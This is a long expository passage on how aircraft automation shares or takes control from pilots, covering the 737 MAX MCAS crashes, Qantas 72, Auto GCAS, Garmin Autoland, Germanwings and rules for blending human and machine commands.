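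Boeing first planned to let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. During development it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, a movement that takes just under ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS gave another nose-down command. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft fully back to neutral each time. If they trimmed only part of the way back, successive commands could add up to far more than 2.5 degrees.

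Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS on the 737 MAX from lowering the nose. On earlier 737s, a firm pull interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled this cut-out while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work at high angles of attack, which a pilot reaches by pulling. A pilot used to the older 737 would have expected the pull to stop the stabiliser.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

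Boeing classified a false MCAS activation as a manageable failure because it assumed pilots would recognise unwanted trim and counter it with the trim switches within about four seconds. If the problem continued, they could turn off the stabiliser's motor with two cut-out switches on the central console. The existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser called for the cut-out switches, so Boeing believed pilots did not need to know about MCAS, and the pilots' manuals did not explain it.

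Boeing had little evidence for its assumption that pilots would respond quickly to unwanted stabiliser movement. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, so they measured only how pilots handle a trim problem when nothing else is wrong.

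### Lion Air flight 610

A repair company in Florida had miscalibrated the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX before the airline installed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta. Their fault report left out much of what had happened, and engineers did not find the cause.

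The aircraft took off again on the morning of 29 October 2018 with its left angle sensor reading about 21 degrees higher than the right. As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's column began to shake, the standard warning of an approaching stall. It shook for most of the flight. Within the first minute the crew also received messages that the two airspeed readings disagreed and that the two height readings did too. None of these warnings identified the sensor as the cause. Boeing had designed an alert for disagreement between the angle sensors, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

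The captain asked for the actions for unreliable airspeed, a reasonable response to what the displays showed. The first officer took three minutes and 40 seconds to find the checklist and begin reading it, and the checklist did not cover the stabiliser.

MCAS first moved the stabiliser when the crew retracted the flaps, about two minutes after take-off. The captain made his first trim input about 11 seconds after that movement began. He also asked for the flaps to be extended again, which ended the conflict because MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, though the crew probably did not know this. Two and a half minutes later they retracted the flaps again, with no discussion on the voice recording, and MCAS resumed.

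Over the next five minutes MCAS lowered the nose 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed it back up. The captain was doing most of what Boeing had expected. But each correction also reset the software, which allowed it to lower the nose again. Because the sensor was still reading high, this cycle could continue for the rest of the flight. During this period the first officer told a controller that the crew had a flight-control problem and were flying the aircraft manually.

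The captain then asked the first officer to take over. According to KNKT's account of the voice recording, the captain did not mention the trimming he had been doing. Over the next minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for about 13, in short bursts. He pulled on the column instead, eventually with a force of 93 pounds (about 42 kilograms). The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

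Both pilots faced the same fault in the same aircraft with nearly the same information, yet the change from one pilot to the other was enough to lose the aircraft. A safeguard is weak if it depends on how long a pilot happens to hold a switch.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines how to counter the unwanted trim, and regulators made those instructions compulsory. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that pilots received instructions but no formal training. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the instructions through an electronic document system that did not show whether pilots had understood them.

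On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The control column started shaking, and the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The BEA, which took part in the investigation, found no sign that the crew had noticed the disagreement messages. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, although the stall-warning procedure forbids it. On the third attempt, it stayed engaged for 33 seconds. The engines stayed at take-off thrust throughout.

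When the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down. The captain pulled with 100 to 125 pounds of force but trimmed up for only two seconds. During a second MCAS command he trimmed for nine seconds, which cancelled that command but not the first. The crew then followed the instructions and used the cut-out switches.

The cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, and the stabiliser was still far out of trim. The crew could then adjust it only by turning a wheel by hand. By then the aircraft was flying above its maximum permitted speed, and the load on the stabiliser made the wheel too heavy to turn. The crew apparently switched the electric trim back on, since the flight recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

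Boeing's instructions mentioned that pilots could use electric trim to reduce the forces on the control column before operating the cut-out switches. The order of those steps mattered a great deal when the column was shaking and the aircraft's nose kept dropping, but the crew had not practised it in a simulator.

### The changes to MCAS

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019. The FAA let it return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the FAA required simulator training on it.

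| Software change | Link in the chain that it breaks |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both angle sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | One faulty sensor triggers MCAS |
| MCAS acts only once each time the angle becomes too high | The pilot's correction is followed by another command |
| The total command is small enough for pilots to counter with the column alone | The stabiliser overpowers the elevators |
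| The two flight computers check each other's stabiliser commands | A computer fault moves the stabiliser unchecked |
| The alert for disagreeing angle sensors works on every aircraft | The crew see only the consequences of the fault |

Comparing the two sensors would have been enough to keep MCAS off on both accident flights. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but MCAS can be left off either way, because pilots can fly the MAX safely without it. The limits on the size and repetition of MCAS commands are a second defence, for instance if both sensors fail in the same way.

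The confusing alarms are harder to remove. One bad sensor can still make the control column shake and the airspeed readings disagree, although the new alert points to the cause. A crew today would face much the same alarms as the two accident crews, but the stabiliser would not be working against them.

### Comparing the three accidents

| | China Airlines 140 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
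| What the pilots knew | The active mode, but apparently not that the stabiliser was moving | Not that MCAS existed | Boeing's written instructions were available |
| What affected the automation | Disconnecting it, but not pushing the column | The trim switches, but not pulling the column | The trim switches, but not pulling the column |
| Stronger command | The autopilot's trim | The pilots' trim while they used it fully, then MCAS | MCAS, because the pilots never fully reversed it |
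| How to end the conflict | Disconnect the autopilot and trim nose-down | Trim nose-up, then use the cut-out switches | Trim nose-up, then use the cut-out switches |
| Time from first opposing command to crash | 87 seconds | About 9 minutes | Less than 4 minutes |

In all three aircraft, the software had almost no information about what the pilot was trying to do. A pilot who pulls hard on the column with both arms very clearly signals disagreement, but MCAS did not use that signal. The modified A300 does use the pilot's force above 400 feet. The commission warned that below that height, a pilot could still push against the autopilot during a go-around and end up badly out of trim.

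The power to override a single command is much less useful when the automation can repeat that command indefinitely. On the 737 MAX, the pilots formally had more authority than MCAS because their trim switches could override it at any moment. Lion Air's crew overrode it more than 20 times, but this did little good because they did not know that the cut-out switches would make their corrections last.

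Extra time did not help much either. Lion Air's crew had about six times as long as the crew at Nagoya, but spent it on a checklist for a different problem. Time helps if the crew can use it to find the cause, and the previous Lion Air flight suggests that another person in the cockpit may help too.

An obvious off switch is only part of the remedy. The crews at Nagoya and over Ethiopia did disconnect the automation, but it left the stabiliser in a position they could not overcome with the column. A better design would warn the pilot how far out of trim the aircraft is, or prevent the trim from getting that far.

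### Design fault or pilot error

The official investigations differ on how much of this to attribute to the pilots. For Nagoya, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed 12 factors, seven of which concern the crew's actions, understanding or teamwork. It attributed two of those seven partly to the position of the go lever and an unclear manual. The other five factors include the missing warning, the conflict between stabiliser and elevators, and the failure to make the modification mandatory. The commission also doubted that routine training could prepare crews to use rarely needed functions under stress, and asked Airbus and the French authorities to review the design with human limits in mind.

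KNKT named nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. In Molloy's summary (*Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019), Boeing was the catalyst, but the crash would not have happened without other failures, including the miscalibrated sensor, the incomplete fault report and the crew's poor coordination.

The Ethiopian investigation caused the sharpest dispute. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributed the crash to MCAS. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" resulting from the false angle reading. The contributing factors also concerned MCAS, not the crew.

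The BEA and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected to the report, though neither denied that MCAS had pushed the nose down. The BEA wanted the report to include the crew's failure to follow the stall-warning and unreliable-airspeed procedures, their attempts to engage the autopilot, the insufficient trimming and the excessive speed. The NTSB went further, arguing that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft.

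Ethiopia's investigators replied, in effect, that this was too much to expect. Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators* quotes a passage in which they wrote that a highly unusual situation "can lead to a total loss of understanding", and that the shaking control column and inconsistent signals had seriously damaged the crew's teamwork.

National interests could have influenced either side, since Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state and Boeing is an American company. The BEA's criticism is harder to dismiss as national bias, because Boeing's main competitor is based in France. Its account of the speed is also convincing. If the crew had reduced thrust, the column and the trim wheel would have taken less force to move, and the pilots might have regained control.

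The BEA's evidence on trimming is weaker. Crews who repeated the flight in Boeing's engineering simulator felt that holding the trim switch until the forces eased was instinctive. But they flew after the accident and presumably knew which failure to expect. Lion Air's first officer, in a real aircraft, did not hold the switch that long.

The American claim that the crew could have recovered and the Ethiopian claim that MCAS caused the crash can both be true. With the same broken sensor and no MCAS, the pilots would have had a shaking column and conflicting displays, but the stabiliser would not have moved against them. MCAS therefore added to q, the model's term for the risk that joint control itself creates, and Boeing relied on pilots to keep that addition small. Three crews met the failure in service, and one landed safely. Three crews are far too few to estimate how often pilots would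 succeed, but Boeing's safety case had depended on almost all pilots succeeding.

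## Automation that limits or overrules the pilot

Boeing did not intend MCAS to overpower a pilot, but some other systems are designed to overrule pilots because pilots sometimes make mistakes. Designers of these systems have to decide how much control the system may take and whether the pilot can stop it when it is wrong.

### Hard and soft limits

Envelope protection can set hard limits or soft ones. A pilot cannot exceed a hard limit while the protection is working. A soft limit resists the pilot, for example by making the controls heavier, but the pilot can override it with enough force.

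Airbus chose hard limits for the A320, which entered service in 1988. In normal operation its pilots cannot bank beyond 67 degrees, stall the wing by pulling back, or pull more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the normal force of gravity). Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner. If the pilot banks a 777 beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards level, but the pilot can hold the bank. The control column also gets heavier as the aircraft slows towards a stall, but the pilot can keep pulling.

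Hard limits help most when the pilot has no time to fly precisely. After a terrain warning, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back and get close to the steepest climb the wing can produce. With soft limits, the pilot has to pull until the stall warning begins and then hold the aircraft there, which takes skill.

Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot should be able to use the aircraft's full capability, even at the risk of damaging it. They often cite China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power on one engine over the Pacific in February 1985, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice the load the structure was required to withstand without permanent damage, and landed with bent wings and parts of the tail missing. A 2.5 g limit would have made the pull-out slower. But the 747 fell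 because it had rolled past the vertical while the captain was preoccupied with its decreasing airspeed, and a limit on bank angle might have prevented the roll.

The 2009 landing of an A320 on the Hudson River is evidence both for and against automation that limits the pilot. American investigators found that the aircraft's protection software let the captain pull the sidestick fully back without stalling, but also weakened his last attempts to raise the nose before the aircraft hit the water.

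Accident rates do not show whether hard or soft limits are safer, because the generation 4 airliners, which have a low rate of loss-of-control accidents, include Airbus types with hard limits and Boeing types with soft ones. Hard limits also do not always apply. Flight 447 lost its stall protection along with its airspeed readings, and Airbus pilots can remove the protection by switching off the units that supply its data.

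Whether a machine should overrule a pilot depends on how often it is right when it does so, and on how much damage it does when it is wrong. Let r be the share of its interventions in which the danger is real, L the loss that it then prevents, and D the average harm from a needless intervention. Overruling the pilot does more good than harm if:

rL > (1 − r)D

If a needless intervention does 1% as much harm as the accident, r, the share of interventions that are needed, only has to exceed about 1%. If it does half as much harm, r has to exceed a third. A machine that often intervenes needlessly can therefore be worth having if those interventions do little harm.

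### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes black out in hard turns, or fly into the ground while concentrating on a target. Crashes of controllable aircraft into terrain cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, takes control for a few seconds to prevent them. It repeats these steps throughout the flight:

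1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now. The recovery is a roll to wings-level followed by a pull of about 5 g.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety margin.
3. While the recovery would still clear the ground, it leaves the pilot in control.
4. When almost no margin remains, it flies the recovery.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, it gives control back.

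The system can wait a long time before acting because it needs no time to react. Suppose an aircraft dives at an angle γ and a constant speed v, and then pulls n g. With g for the acceleration due to gravity, the height it loses before levelling off is:

h = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

At 250 metres a second with a 5 g pull, the aircraft loses about 210 metres while recovering from a 30-degree dive and about 750 metres from a 60-degree dive. In the steeper dive, it loses another 217 metres for each second of delay. A pilot who takes two seconds to respond to a warning would need it more than 400 metres above the height at which the automation has to act. Many pilots at that warning height would be diving deliberately and about to pull up themselves, so the automation avoids most conflicts with them by waiting.

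Its designers ranked their requirements in the order do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions. The system must not endanger the aircraft, and Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, specifies that it should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Avoiding collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In terms of the rule above, the first requirement keeps D small and the second keeps r high.

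The recovery requires no action from the pilot, though Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it. The system therefore does not have to detect whether the pilot is incapacitated, which is difficult. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a cockpit video of the system's fourth confirmed save, in which the pilot was unconscious.

The highest published count of saves comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, whose *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Neither count is dated, so the higher one is probably more recent. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 ground collisions. A count of saves cannot confirm that figure without the number of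 equipped aircraft that crashed anyway. It also doesn't show how often the system interrupted pilots needlessly.

The system's design implies several limits. It can avoid only terrain that is on its map, so it will not avoid a new mast, and an error in the aircraft's position makes it misjudge where all the terrain is. It must not intervene during landings, when the aircraft also descends toward the ground. It cannot recover an aircraft that is too slow or too badly damaged to pull up. A disoriented pilot can also override it when it is right.

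Engineers had a working version in the mid-1980s, but the Air Force took almost 30 years to put it into service. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, attributes part of the delay to limited data storage, and reports that the prospect of saving money eventually persuaded the Pentagon. The system reached the F-35 in 2019. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more aircraft types, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will fit it to its F-16s.

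### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when it pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. People without seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traced the dive to envelope protection acting on false angle-of-attack data.

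The A330 has three units that supply the flight-control computers with speed, angle of attack and other data. For most readings, as for airspeed, the computers take the middle of the three values. Airbus treated the angle of attack differently because sensors 2 and 3 are both on the right side of the nose. If the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong together and outvote sensor 1. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and relied on two further checks:

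- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored both for 1.2 seconds and used the last good figure.
- If a sensor remained wrong for more than one second, they rejected its unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

On flight 72, the first unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, each too short to make the computers reject the unit. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next pair of values without comparing them with the third sensor. Airbus reconstructed the first dive as follows.

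| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike, lasting less than a second | Far too high | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| 1.2 seconds after the first spike began | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26°, the average |

If the false angle-of-attack reading of 26 degrees had been correct, the wing would have been deep in a stall. The stall protection moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down, and a separate correction for high-speed flight added 6 degrees. A larger error would have done less harm, because a reading above 30 degrees would have made the computers change to alternate law and turn off the stall protection.

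Each flight-control computer also has two channels that check each other. A different team wrote each channel's software, which protects against programming slips, but both teams worked from the same specification. The flaw was in the specified method, so both channels had it. Airbus had introduced the flaw in 1991 or 1992 while correcting a problem found in flight tests. Its safety assessment had identified a false angle as a possible cause of a dive, but not this way of producing one.

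The autopilot had disconnected two minutes before the dive, and the captain was flying by hand. His speed and height displays were fluctuating, so he used the first officer's display and the standby instruments. When the nose dropped, he pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before recovering normally. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the computers then changed to alternate law.

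The crew did not know what had caused the dives or whether there would be another. Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, and the fault messages scrolled too fast to deal with. Maintenance staff in Sydney suggested switching off one flight-control computer, which made no difference. The captain trimmed by hand, turned off the autothrust, descended cautiously in wide turns and landed at Learmonth about 50 minutes after the first dive.

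His flying helped, but so did limits that Airbus placed on the protection. The false command lasted less than two seconds, whereas MCAS could keep repeating its own. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the angle stayed high for two full seconds, and the computers would reject the unit if a spike lasted that long. In simulations just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the fault could have destroyed an aircraft.

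The dive was the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, and Airbus redesigned the software afterwards. Flight 447, also an A330, stalled without stall protection and crashed. Two accidents are too few to estimate a rate, and protection that depended on good data could not have helped flight 447. But they illustrate the difference between D and L, since the false activation injured people and the stall killed everyone on board.

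### Garmin's Autoland

Garmin's Autoland is an emergency landing system for light aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It avoids nearby terrain, chooses an airport based on runway size, wind and rain, and flies there. It also makes radio announcements, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Garmin began developing it after the golfer Payne Stewart died in 1999 in a Learjet whose pilots had lost consciousness when the cabin lost pressure.

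Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once and that the system engaged automatically when cabin pressure fell too low. The Air Current, an aviation news service, explains that low pressure first triggers an automatic descent and that Autoland can follow if the descent mode stays on. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

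Garmin Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but neither pilot was incapacitated, and they could have cancelled the system. According to the operator's statement, published in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, they left it on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also could not keep only the functions they wanted. The operator said they were ready to take over.

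The FAA's official account is much less detailed. In ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the system "was activated", without saying how. The FAA told The Air Current that it was investigating. Autoland itself may have partly caused the lost communication, since another pilot in the area recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency.

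A trigger based on cabin pressure makes sense because people short of oxygen judge their own condition poorly, and a pressure sensor is much simpler than a monitor of the pilot's brain or behaviour. But low pressure shows only that the pilots are in danger of losing consciousness.

The distinction matters because Garmin and the FAA based Autoland's approval on incapacitated pilots, which let Garmin meet lower reliability standards than those for automatic landing on airliners. Neither has said which requirements they relaxed. If Autoland crashed on 1 landing in 100, it would greatly improve the odds for a passenger alone with an unconscious pilot, but it would be a hundred times riskier than a manual landing by two healthy pilots whose own risk was 1 in 10,000. Those numbers are invented, and the Colorado crew's risk was certainly higher than on an ordinary flight, so they may well have chosen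 correctly.

They also had little information to help them supervise the system. The flight manual does not mention that Autoland cannot break off a landing and try again, which a pilot would need to know after seeing another aircraft on the runway.

By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin Autoland, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026), and its use in Colorado was still the only recorded emergency use. One success is far too little evidence to estimate its reliability.

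### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and lowered the autopilot's selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The aircraft descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that Lubitz had crashed it deliberately. He had hidden a serious mental illness from his employer.

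Envelope protection did not intervene because the aircraft stayed within its limits of speed, angle and load. The terrain warning sounded but could not move the controls. A system able to reject the pilot's commands might have saved everyone, and software with a terrain map could easily have detected that 100 feet was too low to clear the Alps.

Refusing that one setting would hardly affect honest pilots, since a false refusal would leave the aircraft at a safe height. But Lubitz could easily have got around it by switching off the autopilot and pushing the nose down by hand. A system like Auto GCAS would then have pulled the aircraft up, but a pilot can override Auto GCAS. To stop someone determined to crash, nobody in the cockpit could be able to switch the system off. Even then, that person could cut off the fuel or crash during an approach, when the system has to allow the aircraft to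 descend.

Flight 72 shows the danger of automation that pilots cannot turn off. In December 2008, another Qantas A330 had the same fault, and its crew used a new procedure to shut off the faulty unit's air data after 28 seconds. But pilots who can shut off false data can also shut off true data that a protective system needs. Preventing a malicious pilot from disabling such a system would also prevent crews like those on the Qantas flights from disabling it when its data is false.

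False alarms would also be a problem, because so few pilots try to crash. If a pilot intended to crash on 1 flight in 100 million, and the system overruled an honest pilot on 1 flight in 10 million, there would be ten false interventions for each real one. By the rule above, the system would then do more good than harm only if a false intervention did less than a tenth as much harm as a deliberate crash. Levelling off in cruise would easily meet that condition. Taking away the controls for the rest of the flight might not, because the system would kill as many people as it saved if one in ten of the flights it wrongly took over crashed.

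A system that pilots cannot switch off would also attract attackers, because the crew could not stop it once someone had tampered with it. After the crash, the head of Germany's air traffic control company suggested technology for taking control of an airliner from the ground. That would let someone outside the aircraft help, but attackers could also get in through its radio link. A system without a radio link would be harder to reach, though attackers could still try to corrupt its software or maps during maintenance.

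The cockpit door already involved a similar choice about who should make the final decision. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators required doors that intruders could not force. On the A320, crew outside could enter an emergency code, but the person inside could refuse it. This protected against hijackers who had got the code from the crew, but it also kept the captain out. Within days of the crash, EASA recommended having two people in the cockpit at all times, which added a human monitor without giving software more authority. It relaxed this advice the following year.

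Letting automation overrule the pilot also raises the question of who would be responsible for a crash. Under present rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the flight and is responsible for it. Anna Dietrich, a specialist in aviation policy, told The Air Current that only people, or organisations made up of people, can be accountable. If an aircraft crashed after a machine refused the pilot's command, it would be unfair to blame the pilot, so the manufacturer and the regulator would have to accept more of the responsibility. According to The Air Current, the Colorado pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if Autoland had failed, whether or not they had the information to supervise it.

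These arguments support letting a machine refuse a few commands that are almost never right in normal flight, such as a descent from cruise to an altitude below the mountains, but not giving it a general power to lock the pilot out. The Germanwings crash is strong evidence that pilots can be the danger, but a machine with that power would have to be far more reliable than the one on flight 72, which acted on a false reading despite several layers of checks.

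### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor watches a more complex controller and replaces its commands when a safety limit is near. In a fighter the controller is a person, but it can also be software that engineers cannot fully test, such as a machine-learned pilot. The engineers can then concentrate on proving that the monitor works, which is a much smaller job than fully testing the software.

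Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, tested the idea in a simulator with 28 people who were not pilots. Each played an analyst on a surveillance aircraft with an automated pilot, looking for armed ships among fishing and cargo vessels. The aircraft took damage if it came within range of an armed ship's weapons. In one version, the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern and the analyst had to steer the aircraft around the armed ships. In the other, the automated pilot planned routes around them, and a safety layer corrected any command that would take the aircraft into range.

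When participants had few ships to watch, they took almost no damage with or without the safety layer. When they had many, they took much less damage with the layer, although their missions lasted longer. The layer also made results more consistent across participants. This supports using such a layer when people are too busy to watch the automation closely.

Participants may have known less about their surroundings when the safety layer was on. After the busy missions, 70.3% correctly answered a question about the situation without the layer, compared with 44.4% with it. But the questions differed, so the drop may reflect a harder question. One question used without the layer was how many armed ships had appeared, while one used with it was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the display just as much in both versions, but they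 may not have taken in as much with the layer on.

The safety layer sometimes failed because the software could not find a command that avoided several overlapping danger zones. The aircraft then flew on towards the ships without any warning. Participants who did not notice and change the route had their aircraft damaged, and said afterwards that they trusted the system less.

The failures came in the busiest scenarios, where the layer was most useful and the analyst had the least attention to spare. A warning would have helped only if the analyst still had time to steer away. Auto GCAS reduces this risk by checking in advance that a particular recovery maneuver will still work, and starting it while it can. This is easier over fixed terrain than among moving ships, which can block an escape route after the software has chosen it.

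## Rules for blending and switching commands

Auto GCAS replaces the pilot's command for a few seconds, whereas blended control mixes it with the machine's throughout. The simplest mixture is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a)h + am

Here h is the human's command, m is the machine's command, and u is the command that reaches the aircraft. The machine's share of control, a, ranges from 0 (all human) to 1 (all machine). Some designs fix a in advance and others adjust it continuously, according to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025). Switching is the special case in which a is always 0 or 1 (*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, 2019).

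### What a pilot feels when a computer averages the commands

Suppose that the pilot commands 10 units nose-up, the machine commands 20 units nose-down, and a is 0.5. Counting nose-up as positive, the aircraft receives:

u = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5

Suppose a computer gives equal weight to the pilot's command and its own. The pilot pulls for 10 units nose-up while the computer commands 20 units nose-down, so the nose goes down. If the computer mixes the commands after they leave the stick, the stick feels the same as usual, and the pilot could reasonably conclude that the elevators have failed, that the wing has stalled or that a harder pull is needed. Pulling harder works, but the pilot must pull for 20 units to stop the nose from dropping and 40 to get the 10 units originally wanted. If the computer then disconnects and its weight falls to 0, the aircraft suddenly receives all 40.

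The pilot can't work out the machine's command from the aircraft's response either. A machine that commanded 50 units nose-down with a share of 0.25 would produce the same −5. Even when the machine commands nothing, a share of 0.5 halves the effect of the pilot's commands, so the aircraft seems sluggish. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, argue that this kind of mixing makes it hard for pilots to know when and how to disagree. They also expect it to spoil pilots' sense of how the aircraft handles, which pilots need if the automation fails. Nobody had studied that long-term effect when they wrote.

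Averaging the person's and the machine's commands is useful when both are following the same plan and each makes small, independent errors. If their errors are equally large on average, an equal mixture has half the variance of either command alone. Averaging can be disastrous when they have different plans. Suppose a mast stands straight ahead, and the pilot steers 20 degrees left while the machine steers 20 degrees right. Either turn alone would avoid the mast, but the average of the two keeps the aircraft flying straight into it.

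*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes this failure in general terms, and *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that predicting when it will happen can be very hard. Even so, *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a robotics paper, describes weighted blending as one of the most widely used ways to combine commands.

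Some designs give the machine more control when it estimates the person's goal with high confidence. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) describes this method. The person finishes sooner and with less effort if the estimate is right, but if a high-confidence estimate is wrong, the person has the least control when they most need to correct the machine.

### Force feedback on a shared stick or wheel

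In force-feedback control, which engineers call haptic shared control, the person and the machine push on the same stick or wheel. Its position alone determines the command, so the person can see and feel the command the vehicle receives.

A common design imitates a spring. A motor pulls the steering wheel towards the machine's preferred angle, θₘ, and pulls harder the further away the wheel is. The driver's arms behave roughly like a second spring, pulling towards the driver's preferred angle, θₕ. If the two springs have stiffnesses kₘ and kₕ, and nothing else acts on the wheel, it settles at the angle θ where their torques balance:

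θ = (kₕθₕ + kₘθₘ)/(kₕ + kₘ)

This is the weighted average again, with the machine's share a equal to kₘ/(kₕ + kₘ), but the driver can change that share by tensing their arms. If the driver aims 10 degrees right, the machine aims 20 degrees left and both are equally stiff, the wheel settles 5 degrees left. If the driver becomes three times as stiff as the machine, the wheel moves to 2.5 degrees right. The driver can also feel the machine pulling the other way, which the pilot in the earlier example could not.

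The designer still has to choose the machine's stiffness, because a stiff spring is hard to overpower and a weak one gives little help. Abbink and colleagues found that designers mostly chose it by trial and error. One simulator study, *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), limited the guidance to 5 newton-metres so that drivers could always override it. Drivers can't override every force-feedback system. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a system for teaching racing drivers, the motor at its highest setting cancels the driver's torque and takes full control.

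### Experiments with force feedback

Force feedback usually improves routine driving. Abbink and colleagues report that a system built by Griffiths and Gillespie in 2005 improved lane-following by at least 30% and reduced the demand on drivers' eyes by about 29%. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a study by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers who had 1.4 seconds before contact had a hit rate of 15.2% with force feedback and 21.2% when steering manually.

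The benefit can disappear when the guidance is wrong. When Griffiths and Gillespie put obstacles in the middle of the path their system was following, drivers used more effort and hit more obstacles with the guidance than without it. Della Penna and colleagues later made the wheel looser around any angle that led to the obstacle. The driver chose which side to pass, and the system then helped to steer that way. In a simulator, this reduced crashes and effort, and drivers responded at least a tenth of a second sooner than without help. It also avoids the problem with the mast, because the system does not steer toward either side until the driver has chosen one.

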